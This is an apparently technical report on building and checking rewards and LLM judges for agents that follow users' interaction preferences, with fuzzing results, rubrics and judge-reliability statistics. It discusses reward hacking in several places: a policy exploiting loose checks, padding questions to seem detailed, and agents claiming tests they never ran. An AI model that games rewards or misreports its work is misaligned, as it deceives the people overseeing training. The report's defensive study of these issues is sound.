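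**Capitals.** Python's `isupper()` returns true if a text contains at least one capital letter and no lower-case letters. It correctly rejects "Does the JSON API return HTTP 404?". A looser rule that required half the words to be in capitals would accept that sentence, because three of its six words are acronyms. However, the strict check also rejects any question that quotes a lower-case name from code, such as `remove_column`, which can't be capitalised because Python treats `REMOVE_COLUMN` as a different name. It also accepts "QUALE VERSIONE USI?", which is Italian, although the preference asks for English, so a language identifier would have to check the language.

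**Sentence counts.** The table below applies three simple counting methods to messages that each contain three sentences. The first method counts every full stop and question mark. The second counts only those followed by a space or the end of the message. The third counts only those followed by a space and a capital letter, or by the end of the message.

| Message (three sentences) | Every mark | Mark and space | Mark, space and capital |
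|---|---|---|---|
| The error is in table.py. I ran it twice. What did you change? | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| I removed a column, e.g. flux. It worked. What did you change? | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| I tried one library, e.g. Astropy. It worked. What did you change? | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| I ran the tests. pytest passed. What did you change? | 3 | 3 | 2 |

None of the methods gets all four right. Replacing "e.g." with "eg" before counting corrects both stricter methods' counts for the second and third messages. They then disagree only about the last message, where a sentence starts with the lower-case name of a program. A developer could accept the count when the two methods agree and send the message to a judge when they don't. A fixed list of abbreviations won't be complete, and "etc." is difficult even when listed, because it can end a sentence.

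### Testing a rule before training

The hand-made sessions above can start a permanent test suite. Someone writes the expected verdict for each session before running the rule, and the rule has to match every verdict after each later change. The suite needs sessions that follow the preference as well as sessions that break it, because a rule that rejects everything would pass a suite made only of sessions that break it.

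A second group of tests changes a session in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict. Checks of mathematical answers show how often this goes wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the correct answer. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers that it was supposed to handle. For rules about questions, useful changes include:

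- adding a second set-up message before the task, which changes the verdict of the printed `only_begin`;
- inserting the tool's name into a file that the agent opens, which does the same;
- merging three one-question turns into a single turn, which should leave "at least three questions" satisfied but lowers `answer_more` from 0 to −2.

Some changes should reverse the verdict, such as moving an agent's only question from its first message to its last. If a user wants several questions at once, deleting two of a turn's three questions should change a pass to a fail, but the printed `ask_many` returns 0 before and after the deletion.

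For rules this small, a program can also generate every short session. There are 40 possible sessions with up to three ask turns and one to three genuine, distinct questions in each turn (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). The agent asks at least three questions in 36 of them, and the printed `answer_more` wrongly penalizes nine of those 36, or a quarter. It has no false passes here because the generator never produces an empty question. The printed `ask_many` passes four sessions. Two have several questions in one turn, one has a single question and one has none. `no_ask` is right in all 40.

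Richer sessions have too many combinations to list, so developers use fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of awkward inputs automatically. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to reward code for three kinds of output: answers to arithmetic problems, tool calls in JSON, and short Python programs. The method runs as follows:

1. Write some seed tasks with known correct answers.
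2. Generate faulty responses by category, such as a wrong tool name, a repeated key or a JSON object buried in other text.
3. Score each response with two versions of the check, a loose one and a strict one.
4. Save both verdicts and examine every response that the loose version accepts and the strict version rejects.

Over ten runs with different random samples, the loose checks accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict checks accepted none. Ray also tightened the loose checks one step at a time to find out which fix rejected the most wrong answers. Of 500 wrong tool calls, a check that only looked for the required keys accepted 437. Also checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and checking the argument values reduced it to 187. Rejecting extra fields reduced it to 124, and rejecting repeated keys to 62. Requiring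 the response to be one JSON object and nothing else eliminated the rest.

The loopholes were also easy to find without reading the code. A search that submitted ready-made responses and looked only at the reward found one within two attempts in 98 of 100 tool-call trials. A simple learning program that chose among response templates was trained on the loose tool-call check and ended with a perfect average reward, but only about 18% of its responses passed the strict check. When it was trained on the strict check, its reward and strict pass rate were equal, at about 92%.

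These percentages don't estimate how faulty real reward code is, because Ray planted the bugs deliberately and designed the faulty responses to target them, and the learning program wasn't a language model. Ray's test of existing libraries is closer to practice and had milder results. math-verify, a checker for mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right number but lacked the final-answer marker that Ray's strict check required, so the disagreement is partly about which formats to allow. jsonschema, a library that validates the structure of JSON, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them, so this result doesn't show how it treats a readable but wrong call. A fuzzing report should therefore state how many inputs the rule could read, alongside its false passes and false fails.

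The same method works for preferences about questions. The generator sets the number of ask turns in each session, the number of questions in each turn and the position of each turn, and adds distracting text such as a file that contains the tool's name. Because the generator places the questions, each session comes with the right verdict. The developer can then run the printed rule and the improved one on thousands of sessions and read the cases where they differ. This comparison can't reveal an error that both versions share. For example, both pass an agent that asks "OK?", "Ready?" and "Shall I go on?" in three separate turns, so the suite has to keep that session with a verdict that a person wrote.

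## Writing a rubric for a simulated user to apply

For 14 of UserVille's preferences, the model that plays the user also judges the agent's questions. Sun and colleagues give it a one-sentence criterion for each preference, and it tags every question `[Reward 1]` if the question meets the criterion or `[Reward 0]` if it doesn't. A program then multiplies the number of zeros by a fixed penalty, which is 0.1 for four of the preferences and 0.5 for the other ten. If a user who wants short questions receives two long ones and a short one, the total penalty is 0.2.

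The formula counts only zeros, so if the model omits or misspells a tag, the agent gets no penalty for that question, just as if it had passed. A safer program would require exactly one valid tag per question and run the judge again when it finds none.

For two of the preferences, code can check the tags against the simulated user's replies in saved sessions. The multiple-choice user and the amateur user are both supposed to reply "I don't know" to the wrong kind of question, so the model contradicts itself if it gives a real answer as one of these users but tags the question 0. An "I don't know" with a tag of 1 isn't a contradiction, because the user also gives that reply when the precise prompt doesn't contain the answer.

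### Where the criteria and the preferences differ

| What the user wants | What the judge checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions "very short and to the point" | "one short sentence" | Stricter: "It fails on `flux`. Which version?" has two sentences |
| "sufficient context and explanation" | "detailed and well contextualized" | Equally vague: neither sets a minimum |
| Selection questions (A/B/C) | "provides options" | Looser: "Was it the time column or another one?" could pass |
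| Questions an amateur can answer | "simple/commonsense" | Vague: it depends on what this amateur knows |

The strict criterion for short questions does little harm because an agent can usually fit a short question into one sentence. The vague criteria are worse because the judging model has to set the threshold. A judge can easily mistake length for being "detailed and well contextualized", so it may pass a long question that contains nothing useful. The question in the published time-series session is almost 100 words long, and the criterion gives no way to tell whether it passes because of its content or its length.

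### A rubric for detailed questions

The following rubric replaces "detailed and well contextualized" with something two people could apply and mostly agree on.

```
PREFERENCE  The user prefers detailed questions with
            sufficient context and explanation.

SCOPE       Judge each message sent through the question
            tool, as a whole. Ignore whether the question
            was necessary, polite or easy to answer.

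PASS (1)    The message contains both:
            - context: something specific that the agent
              found or tried, such as an error or a test
            - explanation: why the answer matters

FAIL (0)    Anything else, however long.

EXAMPLES
  1  "Removing a column from a new table works for me, so
     an earlier step must cause the error. What did you do
     before removing it?"
  0  "What exact steps lead to the error?"
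  0  "I have studied the project in great depth and weighed
     many causes. What exact steps lead to the error?"
     (long, but nothing specific)
  0  "The error comes from table.py. Which Python version
     do you use?" (context without explanation)

BORDERLINE  A follow-up may rely on context in an earlier
            message if it refers to that message.
            Several questions may share their context, but
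            each needs its own explanation.

EVIDENCE    Find the step that supports the stated context.
            Complete record, no such step: 0
            Record cut off or missing: NO VERDICT

OUTPUT      The step relied on, then 1, 0 or NO VERDICT
```

The two parts of the pass condition come from the user's words, "context" and "explanation", so the agent isn't held to a standard it was never told about. The second failing example matters most for training, because padding is the easiest way to make a question look detailed.

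The evidence rule distinguishes two cases that a simple "if unsure, fail" rule would treat the same. An agent that mentions a test it never ran should fail. But if a logging fault has lost half the session, the agent has done nothing wrong, and a score of 0 would only add noise to the reward. The developer can drop that session or judge it again.

### Who judges and what the judge reads

Using the simulated user as the judge adds little computation, because it has to read every question anyway. But if it misunderstands a question, both its reply and its verdict can be wrong. Changing the simulated user's model also changes the judge. If Sun and colleagues had used a separate, fixed judge, they could have attributed the differences in adherence across their five simulated users to the users' replies.

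*PB-GRPO* gives a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a description of the user, the hidden preference, the specified reactions to good and bad behaviour, and the dialogue.

A judge's role and the evidence it sees can greatly affect how well its ratings predict task success. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), models rated about 3,700 conversations, mostly between simulated customers and customer-service agents. In one set-up, the judge took the role of a shopper and rated how the conversation felt, without seeing the task or the agent's tool calls. In the other, it took the role of a supervisor, read the full transcript and rated whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the problem. Compared with an independent check of task success, the shopper's ratings had an AUC of 0.49 and the supervisor's had an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives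 a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is chance.

That result doesn't show that simulated users judge adherence badly, because the two set-ups differed in role, evidence and rubric, and the outcome was task success. Three people who rated their satisfaction with a sample of 150 conversations did no better than the simulated shopper, at 0.44, so satisfaction was the wrong thing to ask about. A user sees everything needed to judge "multiple choice only", but judging "try first, ask only when blocked" also requires the tool calls, which a user normally doesn't see.

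Bodhwani and colleagues also found that a Claude judge favoured Claude agents. On a seven-point scale, its scores relative to a GPT judge's were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents. UserVille's training avoids this particular bias because the judge is an OpenAI model and the agent isn't. However, the judge could have favoured the OpenAI models that Sun and colleagues used for comparison.

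The judge can also read either one message at a time or the whole session. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, human annotators labelled every message the agent sent in 100 sessions to validate the judges. Labelling each message shows where an agent went wrong. The judge in *PB-GRPO* gives the whole dialogue one score that takes account of earlier violations and any recovery. This is reasonable for a preference such as wanting sympathy, where an agent can make up for a bad start. But if a user asks for one question at a time and the agent sends three, later messages can't undo the violation, so message-level verdicts suit UserVille's preferences better. The judge can still receive the earlier steps that bear on the message.

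### Yes/no verdicts or scores

Guo and colleagues have a judge score each response from 1 to 5 and give a very short reason. The judge in *PB-GRPO* returns a number between 0 and 1, and a dialogue succeeds if it scores above 0.70. Scores like these can separate a slight lapse from complete disregard, but only if the rubric defines the levels, since otherwise one model may give a 3 where another gives a 4.

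Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, get a graded reward from yes/no verdicts. Their method first derives general rules for good responses from examples of people's and models' choices:

1. A reasoning model reads two responses to the same prompt, is told which one was preferred, and explains why.
2. The model extracts rule-like statements from its reasoning.
3. It merges the statements from all the examples and removes near-duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of them. One dataset produced 25 rules.
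4. During training, a smaller model answers yes or no for each rule, and the reward is the share of rules satisfied.

The reward is (1/K) · Σ sᵢ, where sᵢ is the verdict on rule i and K is the number of rules. Wang and Xiong multiply this reward by 10, subtract 7.5, and add the result to the score from a conventional reward model, a network trained to predict preferences. With 25 rules, each rule is worth 0.4 points.

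They argue that a yes/no decision is simpler than a continuous score and therefore less prone to error, but they didn't test the same judge with both formats. To test the judge's consistency, they ran it 100 times per rule on a few dozen responses, with random sampling switched on. On average, about 83% of the runs gave the majority answer. The lowest possible figure for a yes/no question is 50%, so this is less impressive than it sounds. It also measures only consistency, since a judge that always answers yes would score 100%.

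Their prompt also shows how easily a verdict can come to depend on a second criterion. The judge may answer yes only if the response satisfies the rule and does so concisely, so a "no" on the rule about citations may just mean that the response was too long. The trained model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark that corrects for length, against 16.8% for the best baseline. When Wang and Xiong removed the conciseness condition, its win rate fell to 16.5%. Most of the gain on that benchmark therefore depended on a condition that wasn't in the extracted rules.

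Averaging is the useful part of this method for a stated preference. The rubric for detailed questions could return separate verdicts for context and explanation, so that a question with only one of them earns half the credit. "No commas" can't be split this way, and scoring it from 1 to 5 would add nothing.

Judging each criterion in its own call keeps one verdict from influencing another, but the extra calls slow training. On the same hardware, one pass of training took Wang and Xiong 15 hours with the 25 rules and 4 hours without them. UserVille's users have only one preference each, but the same model also estimates how much effort each question demands. Judging adherence in a separate call would make it less likely that a question in the right format fails on adherence because it is tiresome to answer.

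### PrefIx: recorded interactions and several judges

Unlike UserVille, *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents instead of training them, and its users never state their preferences. The agent has to infer them from an earlier conversation and the user's behavior. The preferences cover 14 attributes of interaction, such as how often the agent asks for confirmation, how much it reveals about its tools, and what it does after an error. Each attribute has two or three settings, making 31 settings in total.

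The agent has 13 tools for interacting with the user. It uses ten to present information, such as which tool it is about to use, and three to stop work and request confirmation, missing information or clarification. A request for confirmation doesn't count if the agent makes it in ordinary text without calling the tool. This extends UserVille's `ask_user` to nearly everything the agent might tell or ask the user, so the record includes the type and timing of each interaction.

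Li and colleagues also write a reference sequence of calls for each setting. With A and B as two actions in the task, some of them are:

| Preference | Reference sequence |
|---|---|
| Confirm every action | confirm, A, confirm, B |
| Confirm once for a group | confirm, A, B |
| Never ask for confirmation | A, B |
| Collect all information upfront | ask, A |
| Collect information gradually | ask, ask, A |

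Li and colleagues use a language model to compare these sequences with the record, although code could do this for many of them. The model can allow for harmless differences but can also miss a violation.

Some reference sequences don't match the users' preferences. One user wants to approve any change of tool after a failure, but in the reference sequence the agent only notifies the user before switching. A user who wants the agent to take the initiative has the same sequence as one who wants it to wait for permission. In these cases, a judge has to rely on the written description, and a rule built from the sequences would give the wrong result.

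Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 judge each session. These four models are also the agents being evaluated, so each one judges its own sessions as well as the others'. In each call, a judge scores one aspect of the session from 1 to 5. Seven aspects cover the user's experience, such as timing, efficiency and mental effort, and an eighth covers how well the agent followed the user's preference. On that eighth aspect, 1 means the agent repeatedly contradicted the preference, 3 means it followed the preference in some turns and ignored it in others, and 5 means it followed the preference throughout.

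The judge must also justify its score in one or two sentences and cite the turns it relied on. If evidence is missing, it must say so and choose the lowest score it is confident in. The citations make errors easier to find, because a person can open turn 12, for example, and check whether the agent asked for confirmation.

Li and colleagues ran 283 test cases with and without the earlier conversation. Including the conversation raised the average adherence score by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88. Gemini's score rose 32%, while Kimi's rose only 4%.

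### What the reliability figures mean

Li and colleagues report three statistics in support of their judges, and each answers a different question.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures agreement between judges. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between sessions that the judges agree on, as opposed to disagreement and noise. For the average of all four judges, it ranged from 0.795 to 0.846 across the eight aspects. For a single judge it was only 0.492 to 0.578, with adherence lowest. The higher figures follow from the lower ones by a standard formula for averaging k judges:

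ICC_k = k · ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC₁).

For adherence, this gives 4 × 0.492 / (1 + 3 × 0.492) = 0.795. A developer who uses only one of these judges as a reward gets a reliability of 0.49, not 0.79. Averaging can't remove an error that all four judges share. If they all favoured long explanations, for example, they would agree more closely and the ICC would rise.

Running one judge repeatedly wouldn't help much either, because each judge's scores varied by about 2% or less on average over 20 runs on five sessions. The disagreement between judges therefore suggests that they interpret the scale differently.

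*Cronbach's alpha* measures internal consistency, or how closely the scores for different aspects rise and fall together. It was 0.943 across the seven aspects of user experience, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.7 between any two aspects if their scores vary by similar amounts. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the aspects are distinct but belong to one underlying quality. The result is equally consistent with judges that form one overall impression and repeat it seven times. A judge that ignored the content and scored every aspect by the length of the session would have a perfect alpha. The calculation also excludes the adherence score, so it doesn't show whether the judges assess preferences correctly.

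*Spearman's correlation* with human ratings is the only one of the three that compares the judges with people. Five volunteers rated 20 sessions using the same criteria, without seeing the models' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, and adherence had one of the highest, at 0.75. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the scores, so a judge that rated every session one point too high could still have a correlation of 1. That error wouldn't change how agents rank, but it would produce false passes if a reward treated every score of 4 or more as success. The sample is also small. If the 20 sessions are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.75 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.9.

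### Checking claims against the record

An agent's question can include its own account of what it did, as in "I ran the tests and they all pass, so what am I missing?" The developer can withhold the agent's private reasoning and closing summary from the judge, but not the question.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a system called Sauron that treats such statements as leads to check. It works in four steps:

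1. A small model groups criteria that probably depend on the same evidence.
2. For each group, an investigator model searches the session record and the final state of the files and data. It proposes specific claims, each with the location of its source.
3. A verifier retrieves the source. It compares exact values with code and sends claims that need interpretation to another model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage.
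4. The investigator proposes a verdict for each criterion, and the system accepts it only if verified claims support it.

To answer the question about the tests, the investigator would have to cite the tool call that ran them. If that call's output showed two failures, the verifier would reject the claim.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria that people had already labelled as met or unmet, taken from 100 sessions with a personal-assistant agent. Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96 for detecting unmet criteria, while a judge that read only the agent's final response reached 0.65. On the 411 criteria about how the agent had worked, which are closest to interaction preferences, Sauron scored 0.97 and the response-only judge scored 0.77.

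They also planted faults in 637 sessions and paired each with a clean version. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty sessions and 2% of the clean ones. The judge that read only the response flagged more of the clean sessions (68%) than the faulty ones (51%). When given the full record, it flagged 84% of the faulty sessions and 13% of the clean ones.

Most of Sauron's benefit comes from seeing the record of the agent's work. In a smaller test, F1 fell by 0.15 when Sauron could see only the final state. Skipping the step that verifies claims lowered F1 by just 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. For UserVille's short questions, a sensible first step would be to show the judge the relevant tool calls and require it to cite one. The full system may be worth its cost only for preferences that depend on long stretches of work. Sanayei and colleagues haven't yet used Sauron as a training reward, so it's unknown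 how well it would resist an agent that learns to mislead it.

Sauron's instructions also distinguish missing evidence from a criterion that doesn't apply. If Sauron can't verify a criterion, it returns "not met" and leaves a note for a person to review. A format rule with nothing to apply to, such as a rule about negative numbers in a report without any, counts as met. Wang and Xiong's judge also treats an inapplicable rule as satisfied. In UserVille, that default would pass every session that contains no questions, which is another reason to check in code first whether the trigger occurred.

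Good evidence doesn't make up for an unclear criterion. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with the human labels, and all but three were disputes about how to read the criterion. In 34 of them, Sauron returned "not met" because of the literal wording or a single clause, while the annotators considered the criterion satisfied overall. UserVille's "one short sentence" would cause the same dispute over "It fails on `flux`. Which version?", and searching the record could not settle it.

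## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false pass rewards an agent that broke the preference, and a false fail penalizes one that respected it. A developer has to measure the two separately because false passes raise the agent's score, false fails lower it, and the size of each effect depends on how often the agent respects the preference.

### How error rates distort a score

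Suppose a judge passes 90% of the sessions that follow a preference and fails 85% of the sessions that break it. The first figure is its sensitivity and the second its specificity. On average, this judge would report the following scores for three agents:

| True adherence | Compliant sessions it passes | Violating sessions it passes | Reported adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% | 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% | 30% |
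| 60% | 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% | 0.40 × 0.15 = 6% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% | 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% | 82.5% |

The judge's errors raise the worst agent's score and lower the best agent's. The score is correct at 60% only because the false passes and false fails cancel out there.

If the developer knows both rates, the distortion is reversible. With p as the true adherence,

observed = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity).

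Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed = p · (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.20 for the first agent and (0.825 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.90 for the last. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

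The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the verdicts distinguish compliant sessions from violating ones. Here J is 0.75, so the true gap of 70 points between the worst and best agents shrinks to 52.5 points in the reported scores. If J is 0, the judge passes violating sessions as often as compliant ones. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction then fails because it would divide by zero.

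*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a real judge. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study used those two rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. This calculation assumes that the error rates are the same across all those pairs. That is also the weakest assumption for a developer whose agent is changing during training.

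### RuVerBench: judges on research reports and coding sessions

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges on their benchmark, RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items pairs an agent's output with one written criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the other 843 it is the record of a coding session, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The team then rechecked every disagreement against the evidence.

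The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages sensitivity and specificity:

BAcc = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)],

where TP counts correct passes, FN false fails, TN correct fails and FP false passes. The score for each domain is the average over four categories of criteria. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because the coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. A judge that always answered yes would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

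Two of the categories resemble interaction preferences. The Format category in the research domain covers structure and presentation. The Rules category in the coding domain covers safety, system and project rules, including constraints on how the agent communicates.

| Judge | Research, overall | Format | Coding, overall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 95.6 | 86.5 | 87.3 |
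| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 93.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 91.7 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 49.7 | 61.7 | 55.2 |
| Human reference | 94.49 | | 90.50 | |

The best judge in each domain comes within about a point of the human reference, which is the average of two groups' scores. On coding, the hired annotators scored 94.76 and the internal group 86.24, so GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group and clearly worse than the hired annotators. The comparison also favours the people, because their own labels became the correct answer wherever the two groups agreed.

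As a judge, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, is only four points behind the leader on Format but 22 points behind on Rules. A small model might therefore be good enough to check "exactly three sentences" but not "try first, ask only when blocked", which requires reading the session.

The J in the correction formula equals 2 · BAcc − 1, where BAcc is balanced accuracy, so a balanced accuracy of 89.4% gives a J of about 0.79. But balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error the judge is more prone to. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity scores 87.5%, and so does a judge that fails a quarter of compliant sessions and never passes a violating one.

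Peng and colleagues examined the leading judges' mistakes and found two main types. In the first, the judge passes work that only partly meets the criterion. One criterion asked the agent to combine similar tests into parameterized ones, and GPT-5.4 passed a session that combined only some of them. In the second, the judge adds a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the right safeguard because the report didn't explicitly call it necessary. In another case, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output when the criterion required Chinese, because the English matched the language of the user's prompt. That kind of mistake would matter to UserVille's Italian speaker.

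GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions and often treated optional or untriggered conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became permissive and Claude stayed strict. On average, only 16.1% of the three judges' errors overlapped in research and 20.6% in coding. A panel of different models might correct many of each other's mistakes, but RuVerBench didn't test such a panel.

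It did test three cheaper adjustments, using six judges and a fifth of the items:

- *A strict prompt* told the judge to pass only explicit and complete satisfaction. On coding sessions it raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. A prompt that accepted equivalent wording lowered five of the six.
- *Batching* put several criteria into one call. On research reports the effects were small and mixed. On coding sessions every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria, and Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with just two.
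- *Voting* took the majority of repeated verdicts from the same judge. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes and was largest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at about four points on coding.

A fifth of the coding items would include only about 29 unmet criteria, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The batching result is still relevant to UserVille, where one model judges both effort and adherence.

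Voting has a limit that follows from the arithmetic. If each verdict is correct with probability q, independently of the others, an odd number k of votes gives the right majority with probability

Σ C(k, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k.

Taking the majority of five independent votes raises the chance of a correct verdict from 80% to 94% when q = 0.8, but lowers it from 40% to 32% when q = 0.4. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

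RuVerBench excluded criteria that required a subjective preference judgement, combined several independent conditions or depended on missing information. It therefore doesn't test whether a judge can assess criteria like "includes a joke", "simple/commonsense" or "detailed and well contextualized", and its scores apply best to UserVille's concrete preferences.

### Harder cases and lenient judges

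Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, selected cases on which judges disagree. They took instructions and criteria from existing benchmarks, collected responses from various models, and had four judges assess each response against its full list of criteria at once. They discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then assessed each remaining criterion separately. The criteria on which they now agreed formed an Easy set of 2,034 items. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations, and the items on which these two models agreed formed a Hard set of 1,452.

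On the Easy set, balanced accuracy ranged from about 64% for the smallest models to 90% for the best. QwQ-32B, which served as the judge in VerIF's training, scored 80%. On the Hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 56%, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and o3 scored 85%. GPT-4o's score gives a J of 0.12, so a real improvement of 50 points on cases like these would be measured as only six points.

These figures overstate ordinary error rates because the selection removed the easiest cases. The labels are also imperfect. They matched human labels on 85% of a 160-item sample, and o3, which leads the Hard set, helped create them. *RubricEval* is more useful for comparing ways of judging. When asked for reasons before its verdict, GPT-4.1 scored 82% judging one criterion per call and 70% judging the whole list at once. Both scores were about seven points higher than without reasons.

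Judges had trouble with criteria such as format structure, where the accuracy of four judges ranged from 67% to 86%, and keeping to a role or persona, where it ranged from 71% to 82%. Pan and colleagues suggest using rules to check format. RuVerBench's Format scores are much higher, probably because its judges are newer and the cases selected are less difficult.

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found that models judging agents' work approved most of the successes but also many of the failures. Most of the errors were approvals of failed work, a tendency they call agreement bias. They gave the models screenshots and actions from about 1,300 recorded sessions in which agents used websites or desktop software, and asked whether each agent had completed its task. Scripts with access to the software's final state supplied the correct answers.

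| Judge | Successes it passed | Failures it failed | Same, with two-step judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% and 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% and 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% and 87% |

With the one-step rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that succeeded 20% of the time would appear to succeed 55% of the time. Majority voting barely helped, because the judge's most frequent answer on a failed session was often wrong. The bias was worse with a yes/no scale than with a scale that had a middle category for partial success. In one test on web tasks, the judge caught 47% of failures with three categories and 36% with two.

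Two-step judging reduced the bias. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot and describes what good performance would involve. It then reads the whole session alongside that description. Every judge caught more failures with this method, but usually also rejected a few more successes. Some of these rejections were reasonable. For example, the scripts accepted an agent that bought the first search result when told to buy the cheapest product, if that result happened to be the right one.

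Succeeding at a web task isn't the same as following a preference, and judges aren't always lenient, since GPT-5.4 was strict in RuVerBench's coding sessions. But agreement bias is especially harmful in a reward because it hides the behaviour that training should discourage. A developer could try the two-step method on a preference by having the judge describe an acceptable question before it reads the agent's question.

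### UserVille's simulator swap

UserVille's paper doesn't report how often its judge agrees with people. The closest evidence is the test in which Sun and colleagues ran one trained agent with five different simulated users. The table gives the adherence and task success scores on the software task, with the highest adherence first:

| Simulated user and judge | Adherence | Task success |
|---|---|---|
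| GPT-4.1 | 95.88 | 56.65 |
| GPT-4o | 92.12 | 54.66 |
| GPT-5-Nano (used in training) | 89.26 | 56.26 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 83.73 | 56.66 |
| GPT-5 | 83.25 | 58.06 |

Task success varies by no more than four points across the five models, so Sun and colleagues can fairly call that variation small and take it as evidence that the agent is robust. Adherence, however, varies by 12.6 points, more than half of the 20.2 points that training added. Violations occurred in 16.75% of the scored sessions with GPT-5, about four times the 4.12% with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 also gave the lowest adherence score of the five, although Sun and colleagues say that stronger models give slightly higher scores.

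Only 14 of the 20 preferences use the judge. If the other six scored the same under every model and each preference had equal weight, the spread across those 14 would be about 18 points.

Each swap changed both the judge and the user's replies, and those replies can affect the agent's later questions. Differences between judges alone could produce a spread this large. Suppose two judges read the same sessions, in which true adherence is 92%. The first has the 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity of the earlier example, so it reports 84% adherence. The second passes every compliant session but catches only half of the violations, so it reports 96%.

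The number of questions also points to judging as the cause. The agent asks about 1.2 questions per session on this task, so many sessions probably contain only one. The agent wrote that question before the simulated user had replied, so the model playing the user couldn't have influenced it. Some sessions contain more questions, however, so averages can't settle the matter.

Sun and colleagues could separate the two effects by saving the sessions recorded with each of the five simulated users and having all five models judge every set. This would give a grid of 25 scores, with one row per simulated user and one column per judge. Differences along a row would come from judging, because the sessions are identical, while differences down a column would come from the sessions. The published table contains only the diagonal of this grid, and the other 20 scores would require new verdicts but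 no new sessions.

*RubricEval* includes a small version of this test, in which three judges scored the same responses from one model. When they judged whole checklists without giving reasons, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they judged the same responses one criterion at a time and gave reasons, the gap narrowed from 25 points to 12.

*iPrefBench*, the benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, validates the simulated user and the judge separately, although Claude Sonnet 5 plays both roles. To validate the simulated user, people checked all 89 question-and-answer pairs from sessions with four agents. A reply was valid if the user's profile or hidden task details supported it and it answered exactly what the agent had asked. 86 replies were valid. Two of the three invalid replies were unsupported, and both came in tasks where the agent had no need to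 ask anything and the simulator had to improvise. The third gave a reservation time the agent hadn't asked for. With so few cases, the true error rate could be roughly 1% to 10%.

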